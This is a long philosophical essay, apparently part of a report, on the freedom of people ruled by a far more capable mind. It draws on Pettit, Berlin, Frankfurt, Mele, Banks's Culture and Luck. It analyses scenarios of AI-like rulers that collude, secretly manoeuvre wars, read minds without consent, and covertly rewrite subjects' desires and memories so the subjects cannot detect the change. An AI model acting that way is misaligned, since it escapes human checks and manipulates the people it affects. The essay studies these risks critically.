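Suppose three rulers are roughly equal in strength, any two can stop the third, and the subjects did nothing to bring this balance about. By Kolodny's test, none of the rulers dominates the subjects, because none could interfere while the other two opposed it.

Lovett's conditions could be met if the rulers had a treaty against remaking anyone and each reliably enforced it against the others. The subjects would have to know the terms, but they wouldn't have to control anything. Pettit could object that the rulers might amend the treaty tomorrow without asking the subjects. Lovett could answer that a treaty the rulers could easily amend isn't a reliable constraint, so his view also requires the rivalry to be stable.

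Rival powers may fail to protect people from a ruler that can kill in an instant, because it may act before they can stop it. They could then protect people only by threatening to retaliate. And if one of three rulers turned hostile, the subjects would depend on both of the others, like the slave whose two kind masters refuse to join the third. The two protectors would then dominate the people they were protecting, since either could expose them to harm by changing its mind.

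The greatest danger is that the rulers would cooperate. Would-be muggers in a park may never discover each other or agree on a plan, but far more capable rulers could probably do both in moments. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might find it very easy to team up and that their slave would have reason to be afraid. They still deny that the masters dominate him before they can act together. On that account, the subjects of three rulers could go from free to dominated within hours because the rulers had exchanged some messages.

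Human societies use law to stop the powerful from colluding. Ingham and Lovett point out that competition law keeps firms from making the arrangements they would need to fix prices together, though it doesn't make price-fixing impossible. The three rulers have no authority above them to enforce such laws.

Rivalry also protects the subjects only if the rulers have a reason to object when one of them harms people. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another but still agreed to divide Poland among themselves. Rulers that cared only about their own relative strength might make a similar bargain over their subjects.

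### A ruler that gives up a power

The checks considered so far depend on somebody's will, and Simpson asks whether anything could protect people without depending on one. He argues that social norms can't, because they need people to enforce them, but suggests that machines might one day provide such protection. A mindless barrier that the ruler couldn't switch off would protect the subjects without putting them at anyone else's mercy. However, the ruler may be the only one capable of building it.

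Alimi expresses a similar hope when he suggests that God might cede some control to humans. He compares this to parents accepting legal limits on how they raise their children. He says a full account would have to explain how God gives humans the power to block him, which humans may use it, how they could succeed and what would happen if they did. Believers may also want God to remain all-powerful. He would then have to be able to take the power back, so humans would have it only by his permission.

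A gift from a ruler can become a check on the ruler if the recipients can keep it when the ruler wants it back. King John granted Magna Carta in June 1215 and had the Pope annul it within about ten weeks, but it wasn't worthless, because the barons who had demanded it had soldiers. The subjects of a far more capable ruler couldn't defend a gift by force, so it would become a check only if the ruler made itself unable to take it back.

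Pettit's theory leaves room for self-binding. According to Simpson, Pettit usually insists on outside checks but makes an exception for an inner obstacle that disables a person, as a phobia does. Someone who thinks it wrong to enter your house can change his mind or give in to temptation, but someone with a paralysing fear of thresholds can't come in however much he wants to. If the ruler gave itself an incurable equivalent of that fear about remaking people, it would lose the power to remake them, even though its subjects would have no control over it.

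A ruler may find it difficult to give up a power permanently. A mind able to remake others could perhaps cure its own phobia or rebuild a machine it had destroyed. Pettit, however, says that I don't dominate you merely because I may develop superhuman powers, since a capacity to interfere must be more or less ready to use. A ruler that needed a thousand years to recover a power would have given it up for most practical purposes, while one that needed only an afternoon would have given up very little.

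The ruler might also be unable to give up its power to control people while keeping its other powers. A king who disbands his army is much weaker, but this ruler's power comes from its abilities, and if it destroyed one means of control, it could invent another. To make itself safe, it might have to become less intelligent, which would make it worse at curing diseases and preventing wars, and weaker than any rival that had not done the same.

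### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels show how several of these devices might work together. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, human and machine, most of whom live in huge artificial habitats. Minds run the starships and usually the habitats. The Culture has no money worries and no laws, only manners, which people enforce by leaving offenders off the guest list or writing sarcastic articles about them.

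Banks thought that life in space favoured freedom because leaving was easier there. A government on a planet can surround a rebellious town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave. When the Culture went to war with a species called the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. But the ships that left also had Minds, so their passengers still lived under them.

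A person who leaves alone for another civilisation loses access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, supervises the newcomer's arrival so that he doesn't have too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. Contact has good reason to do this, since some of those who leave would like to set themselves up as gods. But it means people can leave the Culture and still be within its reach.

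Its citizens also have something like a veto. Anyone can call a referendum on any issue, and everyone affected has one vote. But machines usually carry out the result, and humans serve mainly as liaison officers. Votes count for less on a starship, although Banks writes that "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" to their guests. He doesn't say what the guests could do if a ship openly ignored them.

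In Iain M. Banks's fictional Culture, a human who commits murder is offered treatment and followed for life by a "slap-drone", a machine that makes sure he never does it again. The Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, answer only to one another. Unlike a solitary ruler, then, a Mind has a reputation to lose. According to The Daily Omnivore's *The Culture* (2012), Minds judge one another partly by how well they treat the people in their care, and they generally choose well-regarded ship Minds to look after the billions who live in the habitats.

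Banks tests this arrangement in *Excession* (1996). A ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's minds without their permission. Other Minds find this disgusting, shun the ship and give it an obscene nickname, but it carries on. In the same novel, a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel species into starting a war so that the Culture can defeat it. Other Minds grow suspicious, while most humans know nothing about the plot. Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* describes a scholarly debate about the Culture's politics that centres on this book.

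In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), an appreciation in Sci Phi Journal, the philosopher Joseph Heath praises Banks for understanding how far technology could change politics, rather than putting people with spaceships into political conflicts from the distant past. His example is the slap-drone. A society that can assign a drone to supervise anyone at all times may not need a criminal justice system. Drones could plausibly replace prisons, but they don't give an accused person a way to contest what the powerful want to do to him, as courts do.

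The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* is more sceptical. It describes a society with nothing we would call a government, in which "all power remains in the hands of the omnipotent and omnibenevolent Minds." "Omnipotent" overstates the power of any single Mind, since the others can restrain it, but it reasonably describes all of them together from a human's point of view.

Banks acknowledged the inequality. He wrote that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and he used the same phrase in an interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*, where he called the Minds "hyper-clever". He also insisted that nobody in the Culture is exploited. Both claims can be true, because the Minds could treat people very well without giving them any control.

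Pettit would have to call the Culture's humans dominated, since they could neither make the Minds obey a vote nor escape them. Lovett could take a more favourable view if the Minds' manners amount to rules that everyone knows and that the Minds reliably enforce on one another. The *Grey Area* is evidence that these manners don't amount to such rules, at least for a Mind that can bear to be unpopular.

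## When the ruler can change what its subjects want

A veto protects only people who want to use it, and the ruler could make sure that nobody wanted to. Human masters never had much power to change what people wanted. They could preach, bribe, terrify and take over the schools, but some people still wanted things their masters opposed. The ruler can alter desires directly, so it could leave every option open and still have its subjects pass over the ones it disliked.

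Philosophers who lived under human tyrants took comfort from the tyrants' limits. The Stoic Epictetus came to Rome as a slave. His owner was Epaphroditus, a rich man who had once been Nero's slave, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epictetus (55–135 C.E.)*. In one ancient story, Epaphroditus twisted Epictetus's leg, and Epictetus calmly warned him that it would break.

In his *Discourses*, Epictetus argues that the gods put only one thing in our power, our ability to judge how things appear to us and decide what to pursue or avoid. Other people can take everything else, including our lives. When an imaginary tyrant threatens him with chains, he answers that the tyrant can chain his leg, "but my will not even Zeus himself can overpower". One of his heroes is the senator Helvidius Priscus. When the emperor Vespasian ordered him to keep quiet in the Senate or die, Priscus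 replied that the emperor's part was to kill and his own was to die without fear.

Epictetus could say this because his Zeus is a limited god, who tells Epictetus that he would have made his body free too if that had been possible. The ruler has no such limit. It wouldn't need to threaten Priscus, because it could alter him overnight to agree with Vespasian, and the next morning he would speak for Vespasian in the Senate with the same courage.

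A Stoic might reply that the altered Priscus still judges for himself, so nobody has overpowered his will. But this would not comfort Priscus the evening before he was altered. He was prepared to be beheaded because he thought his convictions were safe. Even if the ruler leaves them alone, Priscus keeps them only at the ruler's discretion, as a slave with a kind master keeps his free afternoons.

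### Ten wants and four options

Berlin thought the Stoic answer was a mistake even under human tyrants. He called it a retreat to an inner citadel, and compared it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. He accepted that self-denial can give people serenity and strength. A man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy may be freer than if the enemy had caught him, but he is no freer than if he had beaten the enemy. Berlin considered the doctrine a form of sour grapes, and noticed that it tends to spread when public life is hopeless, as in Greece after the Macedonian conquest.

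Berlin then imagined a tyrant who conditions his subjects to give up their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. If freedom is the ability to do what one wishes, this tyrant has liberated them. Berlin thought the tyrant had instead created "the very antithesis of political freedom". A tyrant of Berlin's day would have needed years of propaganda to do this, and it might not have worked.

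An example shows how far the definition can go wrong. Suppose a subject wants ten things and can have four of them. The ruler could respond in several ways.

| What the ruler does | Things she wants | Wanted things she can have | Satisfaction | Options open to her, out of the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 40% | 4 |
| Opens the other six options | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Deletes the six wants she can't satisfy | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
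| Closes three more options and deletes nine wants | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Deleting six wants raises her satisfaction from 40% to 100% but doesn't change her options. In the last row, she has lost three of the four things she could have had, and her satisfaction is still 100%. So when somebody else controls what she wants, we can't judge how free she is by how satisfied she is.

Counting options avoids that mistake, but it gives the same result whether the ruler deletes six wants or does nothing. If the ruler deleted her wish to organise against it, on the pure negative view she would still be free to organise, because nobody would stop her if she tried, even though she never would. A ruler could secure complete obedience this way without blocking any act.

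Defenders of negative freedom can deal with some of these cases. Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, recalls a similar difficulty in the debate about free will. Some philosophers used to say that a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. Their critics described someone whose phobia makes her unable to choose to touch a red sweet. She would touch it if she chose to, but she still can't. If the ruler gave a subject a phobia of political meetings, we could reasonably say that the ruler had prevented her from attending them. But a subject who has merely lost interest could still go if a friend gave her a good enough reason.

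Pettit's definitions have much the same gap. Interference, as he defines it, affects someone's options, and deleting a want leaves those options unchanged. He would call the subject dominated, but she was already dominated before the ruler changed her desires. So by his definitions, deleting the want doesn't clearly make her less free.

She has lost something closer to what Berlin called positive liberty, which he described as the wish to be one's own master and to be moved by purposes of one's own, "not by causes which affect me, as it were, from outside." Berlin distrusted the idea politically because rulers who claimed to know people's "real" selves had used it to justify bullying their actual ones. They said that a citizen who resisted them secretly wanted what they were doing to him, which Berlin called a monstrous impersonation. A ruler that could change what she wants wouldn't have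 to pretend that she agreed, because it could make her actual self match whatever it thought her real self should be.

### The man who never had to step in

Suppose, however, that the ruler could change its subjects' decisions but never does. Frankfurt (1969) described a very similar case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently.

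In Frankfurt's first example, Jones has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones acts on his original decision and the threat plays no part, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without it. A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty.

So Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather keep this hidden. Black watches Jones make up his mind and can tell what he is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide to do it. But Jones decides to do it on his own, and Black does nothing.

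Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks it would be quite unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened as it would have without Black. Frankfurt also accepts that the action Jones performs "is not up to him". Jones can affect only whether he performs it on his own or because Black makes him.

Philosophers still argue about whether this refutes the principle. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could at least have produced a different sign, such as the twitch. Kadri Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, thinks stories like Frankfurt's give people who start from the commonsense view of responsibility no reason to abandon it. But even if the flicker is enough to save the principle, it leaves Jones with little freedom.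 Only the first moment of his decision is beyond Black's control, whereas Epictetus thought a person's whole will was beyond anyone else's control.

Pettit would say that Black dominates Jones, since Black can interfere whenever he likes and Jones can't check him. This is compatible with what Frankfurt says, because Frankfurt is judging where the act came from (Jones), while Pettit would be judging who had power over the choice (Black). Pettit's own example shows the same thing without the neuroscience. An employee who writes a letter supporting the government because she believes in its policies is answerable for the letter, even though her boss could have sacked her for writing the opposite.

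Someone can be responsible for their actions throughout their life and still not be socially free. Suppose Black watches over every decision Jones makes and, by an extraordinary coincidence, Jones always decides as Black would wish. Jones would deserve full praise or blame for everything he did, even though he could never have done anything that Black opposed. So showing that the ruler's subjects are responsible for their actions is not enough to show that they are socially free.

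The ruler also need not be as demanding as Black, who wants a particular act and would certainly step in to get it. On the pure negative view, that makes Jones unfree to refrain. A ruler that could redirect any decision but wouldn't redirect this one leaves both alternatives open to Jones. Frankfurt and the defenders of negative freedom would then have no complaint on Jones's behalf, but Pettit's complaint would still apply.

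### Plum, Ernie and the goddess

If the ruler does change what its subjects want, even the claim that they are responsible for their actions becomes doubtful. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, gives a mild example. Beth is a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor fails to persuade her to give them up for her work, so he has neuroscientists secretly alter her to care more about studying. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and stays at home.

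Nobody forces Beth to do anything, and she reasons well. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of influence "covert non-constraining control", because the person does what she wants but someone else has determined what she wants. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the many cases that philosophers have built on this pattern.

Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum kills a man called White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about what to do, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide on murder. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason this way. In the third, the selfish society he grew up in trained him to do so. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where the past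 and the laws of nature allow only one future. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring versions differ in any way that affects responsibility, so if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the fourth.

In Alfred Mele's case, which has no button or programmers, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic world to assemble a fertilised egg that will lead to it. The egg grows into Ernie, and thirty years later he does what she planned. Diana never intervenes after creating the egg.

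The argument that philosophers base on such cases usually goes like this:

1. The manipulated person is not responsible for what he does.
2. He does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

Compatibilists, who think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, have to reject one of the first two steps. John Martin Fischer rejects the first in Ernie's case. In *The Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the ordinary way but with very specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intentions don't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. If he is right, Diana's intentions don't affect Ernie's responsibility either.

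McKenna also rejects the first step, by running Pereboom's argument backwards. An open-minded person who starts with the ordinary man in the fourth version has no decisive reason to say he isn't responsible. If neighbouring versions don't differ, she should keep an open mind about the man with the button too. McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically without planning or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report, and we don't usually excuse them for what they do afterwards.

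This is a fair reply to an argument about determinism, but it is less useful for thinking about the ruler's subjects. Even if edited people are as responsible as anyone else, they can still object to what the ruler did. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that manipulated people make us uneasy because they have lost their autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. A subject might deserve blame for a murder even though someone else had chosen her life for her.

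A case with no manipulator helps to separate the harm of having one's values changed from the complaint against whoever changed them. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values change completely during a strange electromagnetic storm, after which she kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be that someone manipulated her. In a separate paper, De Marco and Cyr treat such cases as the standard difficulty for theories that explain the loss of responsibility entirely by the manipulator's role. But a subject whom the ruler had changed in the same way would have somebody to complain about, and Natalie doesn't. Only an agent can take away social freedom, as with the snowdrift and the locked door.

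The ruler would also be in a poor position to blame her. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder, and finds it very hard to believe that God could then blame Ernie. Todd uses this as an argument against compatibilism. His critics answer that God may lack the standing to blame Ernie because of God's own part in the murder, even if other people may blame him. On either explanation, it would be outrageous for a ruler to punish a subject for acting on desires it had given her.

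### Whether it matters where a desire came from

Frankfurt thinks the history of a desire makes no difference to responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way." On this view, a ruler could rewrite a subject's mind completely, and she would immediately be fully responsible as long as she was wholeheartedly behind her new desires and they fit with the rest of her mind.

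Mele answers with two characters, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young he had doubts about his cruelty, but he worked to get rid of them and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, checks it against her values, finds that it fits perfectly, and kills him. Chuck and Sally now have much the same motives and ability to reason, and differ only in their pasts. Most people who hear the story blame Chuck but hesitate to blame Sally.

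Mele concludes that a person does not act freely, and is not responsible for an act, if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Someone has very recently transformed them, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the act now attracts her.
4. Nothing remains of her old values that could help her to refrain, or the new values have such a hold on her that she cannot refrain.

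The hold in the last condition is the kind that Martin Luther's convictions had on him when he said he could do no other. People generally think his protest was his own. Mele thinks a conviction that someone installed last night is different, even if it feels exactly the same.

John Christman offers a historical account of autonomy rather than responsibility. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that gave it to her, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to think about that process without self-deception or anything else that disables her judgement. On this account, desires that people get from parents, friends and books can still be their own. The account counts against Beth's love of studying being her own, since she had already refused to change when the professor tried to persuade her.

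This is hard to apply to the ruler because Beth's answer may depend on when she is asked. She would have resisted before the edit, but afterwards she may think the professor did her a favour, and a thorough editor would make sure she approved. Christman requires clear judgement in order to exclude answers that the process itself has produced. The rest of Beth's mind could still give an independent answer if the ruler rewrote only her attitude to camping. But if it rewrote everything, no independent judge would remain, because the earlier Beth would no longer exist.

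### Whether one edit spoils everything afterwards

Subjects whom the ruler rewrote once and then left alone are harder to judge than Sally. Mele's four conditions require a "very recent" change, so they don't cover an edit made thirty years ago.

Some edits seem to spoil very little even at the time. Mele describes Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. While he sleeps, surgeons secretly replace this belief with its opposite. The next morning he helps to build a house for a charity, as he often does at weekends, but now he thinks he deserves some credit. It would be strange to deny that he does, since he would have helped anyway and the surgeons changed only what he thought about it.

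Editing a subject's desires casts doubt on whether the choices that depend on the edit are free. If the ruler deleted her wish to organise against it, her political choices are suspect, but her marriage and her taste in food probably aren't. The edit can still affect other choices indirectly. If she would otherwise have met someone else at a political meeting and married him, the ruler changed whom she married without altering her feelings about the man she did marry.

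Time can help make an edited subject's values her own if she uses it to revise what the ruler gave her. Mele imagines a woman called Athena, who is created by magic with beliefs and values already in place and can shed any of them. He thinks she might hold her values autonomously from her first moment. An edited subject is in a similar position if she can still drop an implanted value when experience gives her reason to. After thirty years of friendships, quarrels and disappointments, the values she has kept are partly the result of those experiences.

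But the ruler could also have installed a value that no experience would dislodge. Like Goldwater's prison wall, which interferes even with a prisoner who sits still, such a value would keep interfering with her even if the ruler did nothing after the edit. How long ago the edit happened therefore matters less than whether she could undo its effects by thinking.

The ruler never edited the desires of its subjects' children, but they grew up among people whose desires it had chosen, much as Plum grows up in a selfish society in Pereboom's third version. Like all children, they picked up most of their early values from adults who didn't choose their own. Yet the ruler may have known exactly how they would turn out, as Diana knew about Ernie. Their claim to be their own people is stronger if the ruler neither foresaw nor intended what they became, because then they at least are not carrying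 out its plan.

### Consent and later approval

Mele's conditions exclude changes the person consented to, and this seems right. If a smoker asked the ruler to delete his craving for cigarettes, the edit would carry out his own decision. His case would resemble Pettit's example of the man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard.

That man gets his key back after twenty-four hours, but someone who consents to an edit may never want to reverse it, because the edit may remove that wish. A subject who asked the ruler to make her more contented might become too contented to notice that the edit had gone further than she meant. She would have more protection if the change expired after a year unless she renewed it with her old desires restored, though she would still depend on the ruler to restore them.

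Consent is also worth less if it is general. A subject who told the ruler to change her in whatever way it thought best would be permitting it to turn her into someone she might detest. Consent is worth nothing if the ruler produced it, for example by implanting a wish to be changed before asking for her consent.

Later approval is a more popular defence, because parents and teachers depend on it. Berlin quotes the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who thought education must work on the basis that "you will later recognize the reasons for what I am doing now". Berlin was alarmed by how easily people extend this reasoning from schoolchildren to whole populations. Still, most adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read, which seems to give the defence some support.

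A person's later approval of her education is evidence that it was good, because a bad education would have been less likely to produce that approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people later approve of a good education and 30% approve of a bad one. If we initially think a woman's education was equally likely to have been good or bad, her approval raises the probability that it was good from 50% to 75%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But if a ruler always makes its subjects approve of what it has done to them, they approve of good and bad edits alike. Their approval then doesn't change the probability that an edit was good, which stays at 50% if it started there.

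However, a subject's approval might make the edited desire hers from then on, whether or not it shows that the ruler was wise. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people become responsible for what they do by taking responsibility for the workings of their own minds. A person does this by coming to see, from her own evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. An edited subject could do so over the years, as long as the ruler had not simply installed the belief. Fischer still holds that the past matters. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he argues that responsible people must have the right kind of history, whereas Mele requires only that they lack the wrong kind.

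If this is right, a subject's later approval can repair her relation to her own desires, but it doesn't show that the ruler was entitled to change them. A woman whose parents forced her into a marriage may come to love her husband and sincerely say she would choose him now, without thinking that her parents had any right to force her.

### If they can never find out

Beth and Sally woke up surprised by what they wanted, because the people who altered them had left their memories alone. That surprise was a warning, and a more careful editor would prevent it by changing their memories too. Mele imagines scientists creating people with a complete set of false memories copied from somebody else. The ruler could similarly give Beth false memories of a childhood that explained a lifelong love of studying, and change her friends' memories to match.

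Subjects who know that their ruler can change what they want can't tell by introspection whether it has. Frankfurt's view has an advantage here, because if responsibility depends only on the present state of a person's mind, she has some hope of knowing whether she is responsible for what she does. If Mele is right, responsibility depends on facts about her past that the ruler may have hidden from her. She could be like Chuck or like Sally, and she couldn't find out which by reflecting. That is uncomfortable, but it isn't a reason to think Mele is wrong, since people often can't find out the truth about their own past.

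It also doesn't give her much reason to change her mind about anything in particular. If she suspects all her desires equally, she has no reason to prefer any of the alternatives. The ruler may have implanted her love of music, for example, but if she gave up music for that reason, she would be trusting her doubts, which the ruler may also have implanted.

If she knows something about what the ruler would want, though, she should suspect some of her attitudes more than others. The ruler's most obvious choice would be to implant contentment with its rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it edits any given subject, that it makes everyone it edits content with its rule, and that half of the people it leaves alone are content anyway. Then a contented subject has about a 2% chance of having been edited, because 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) is roughly 0.02. On these assumptions, only discontented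 subjects can be sure they haven't been edited. A clever ruler would remove even that certainty by leaving some of its edited subjects with a few complaints.

People have always had to wonder where their opinions came from. A woman who grew up in a strict religious household may doubt whether her faith is her own. But she can meet people who grew up elsewhere, read books her parents would have banned, and see that her brother lost his faith at sixteen. She can make these comparisons because human influence affects people unevenly. If the ruler changed what everyone wanted at the same time, she would have no unaffected person to compare herself with.

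A ruler's power to change what its subjects want affects them even if the ruler has never used it. They can sincerely say that the ruler is good, that they consent to its rule, and that they would use their veto if they needed to. But as long as the ruler could have given them these views, what they say isn't strong evidence, for them or for anyone else. So to have any check on the ruler, they first need a check on its power to change them. They need it before the ruler uses that power, because afterwards they might see no reason to ask for one.

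## Whether less capable minds are better off ruled

Any check on the ruler would have a drawback for its subjects, because if they can block its decisions, they will sometimes block good ones. They may do so often if the ruler understands their affairs far better than they do. Parents don't let toddlers veto their bedtime, and owners have their dogs vaccinated even when the dogs resist. Perhaps people who live under a much more capable mind are in a similar position, and would be better off letting it rule without a check.

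The suggestion that less capable minds are better off ruled conflates several claims. Losing their freedom might not harm them. It might harm them but bring benefits, to them or to others, that outweigh the harm. Or living under a better mind might simply be good for them. This last claim is the oldest, and Plato illustrates it with a story.

### Divine shepherds and natural slaves

In Plato's *Laws*, an Athenian tells a story about the age of the god Cronus. Cronus knew that no human could hold absolute power over others without becoming arrogant and unjust, so he put spirits, who were better than humans, in charge of cities. The Athenian compares this to the way people govern their own herds instead of appointing oxen to govern oxen or goats to govern goats. The spirits looked after humanity with little trouble to either side, and people lived in peace under good laws.

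This is almost a description of the ruler at its best, but the spirits have gone, and the Athenian doesn't advise looking for others like them. He thinks a city under a mortal master has no escape from misery. He advises people to obey the law, which he treats as the work of whatever is immortal in us, and soon adds that those in office should be the law's slaves. Plato wants better beings in charge because power corrupts humans, so his reason supports rule by a more capable being only if power doesn't corrupt that being too, which high intelligence alone wouldn't guarantee.

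The comparison with livestock is also less reassuring than it sounds, because herdsmen eat their goats. Plato's spirits seem to want nothing from the people in their care, which may explain those people's well-being better than the spirits' superiority does.

Plato tells another version of the story in the *Statesman*, where he is less sure that people did well under Cronus. They had no constitutions and no need to farm. The main speaker says that if they used their leisure for philosophy, they were far happier than people are now. If they only ate, drank and told one another stories, he clearly implies that they were not happier. A ruler could give its subjects leisure, but whether they lived well would still depend partly on how they used it.

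Aristotle's claims about natural slavery, in the first book of the *Politics*, are much harsher. He thinks some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, or an animal from a human being. He says these people can follow reasoning but can't reason for themselves, and that slavery is good for them, just as tame animals are safer under human control. The argument fails as a defence of Greek slavery, because the people the Greeks enslaved could reason as well as their owners. But the ruler considered in this report really is far more capable than its subjects, and someone might think the argument works in that case.

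Aristotle's defense of natural slavery doesn't justify rule by a far more capable mind, because he defines a natural slave as someone who lacks the ability to deliberate, not as someone whose master far surpasses him. The ruler's subjects plan their lives, run towns and argue about what to do, and they don't lose that ability when a more capable mind appears. Aristotle also gives a reason to doubt that natural slaves would benefit much. In the third book of the Politics, he says that a master rules mainly for his own advantage and looks after his slave only incidentally, because if the slave dies, the master loses him. A ruler that doesn't need its subjects wouldn't have even that reason to look after them.

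A later passage in the third book is closer to the case of a far more capable ruler. Aristotle imagines a man whose virtue and political ability are so far beyond everyone else's that he would be like a god among men. Aristotle says that law is for equals and that it would be unjust to hold this man to it. He mentions a fable in which the hares demand equal rights for all and the lions ask the hares where their claws and teeth are. Democracies banish people like this man, but Aristotle thinks the best city couldn't banish him or govern him, because governing him would be like claiming to govern Zeus. He concludes that everyone should gladly obey the man, who should be king for life.

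Most of this argument concerns what the city owes the superior man, and very little concerns what he does for everyone else. The fable also fits the argument badly, because the lions point to their claws, while Aristotle's man deserves to rule because of his virtue. Aristotle's argument therefore wouldn't support a ruler that was merely stronger and cleverer than its subjects, though such a ruler could still give the lions' answer.

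In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us, however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't apply to them. They couldn't own anything against our wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Hume thought people adopt rules of justice because everyone gains when everyone keeps them, and we would gain nothing by keeping such rules with creatures who could never make us regret breaking them. His argument doesn't rely on virtue or on benefits to the weaker creatures.

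Hume describes these creatures much as Pettit describes a slave, but he doesn't conclude that holding such power over them wrongs them. He doesn't say the arrangement is good for them either. If he is right, the ruler's subjects can hope for kindness but can't demand anything.

Hume thought animals were too weak to be owed justice. He added that Europeans had imagined the same of the native peoples of America and had then dropped all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, towards them. So he knew that people exaggerate differences in strength when it suits them. But his theory has trouble even where the difference is real. Someone who steals from a paralysed woman with no friends or relatives has nothing to fear from her, and most people would still call the theft unjust and not merely unkind. If justice protects her, being too strong for anyone to punish doesn't exempt the ruler from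 it.

### Luck's two futures

Luck accepts that a dominated people loses something but argues that the loss may be worth it. He compares two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to transform itself. Despite the machine's efforts, people become decadent and start to fear the rest of the galaxy. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one.

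In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against human interests when appropriate, and it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates humanity.

Luck concludes that we should want optimal freedom, not maximal freedom. Optimally free people are as free as they can be, given that someone may exist who could override them and would do so only when it was right. Not every wrong justifies interference, because the good that interference does has to outweigh the freedom it takes away. He thinks it would be a mistake to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

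Luck makes the same point about extraterrestrials. He imagines a civilisation advanced enough to interfere with us whenever it likes, but so wise and benevolent that it would do so only if that were right. He thinks there would be something suspect and self-centred about hoping that no such civilisation exists.

In the story of the two futures, humanity has only a weak complaint against the machine that stops it. But the machine acts for the aliens' sake, and Luck says the second future isn't better for humanity as far as its interests at the time are concerned. A burglar isn't better off because the police caught him. Likewise, the example shows that ruling less capable minds may make others safer, but not that it benefits those minds.

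The story also justifies giving a ruler much less power than this one has. A machine could prevent an interstellar massacre without being able to stop a marriage or rewrite anyone's desires. Someone could agree with Luck about the massacre and still want to strip the ruler of every other power, if that were possible.

A republican might object that courts already stop people from committing atrocities without dominating them, but courts work because most citizens want them to. In Luck's story humanity has decided to attack, so humans would tell the machine to stand aside if they controlled it. Only giving the aliens a share of the control could protect them without leaving the humans at the mercy of a single judge, and the aliens may not even know they are in danger.

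Luck also stipulates that his ruler interferes only when it should. A ruler that was merely very reliable could still interfere mostly with innocent people, because atrocities are rare. Suppose that one large human project in a thousand would become an atrocity, and that the ruler recognises 99% of these but mistakes 1% of harmless projects for atrocities. Out of 100,000 projects, it would stop 99 of the 100 atrocities and 999 harmless projects, or about ten harmless projects for each atrocity. If it made a hundredth as many mistakes about harmless projects, it would stop only about ten of them. Luck expects a superintelligence to see the line between right and wrong interference far more clearly than we do, and on these figures it would need to. Still, stopping ten harmless projects to prevent one massacre might be justified, depending on the projects.

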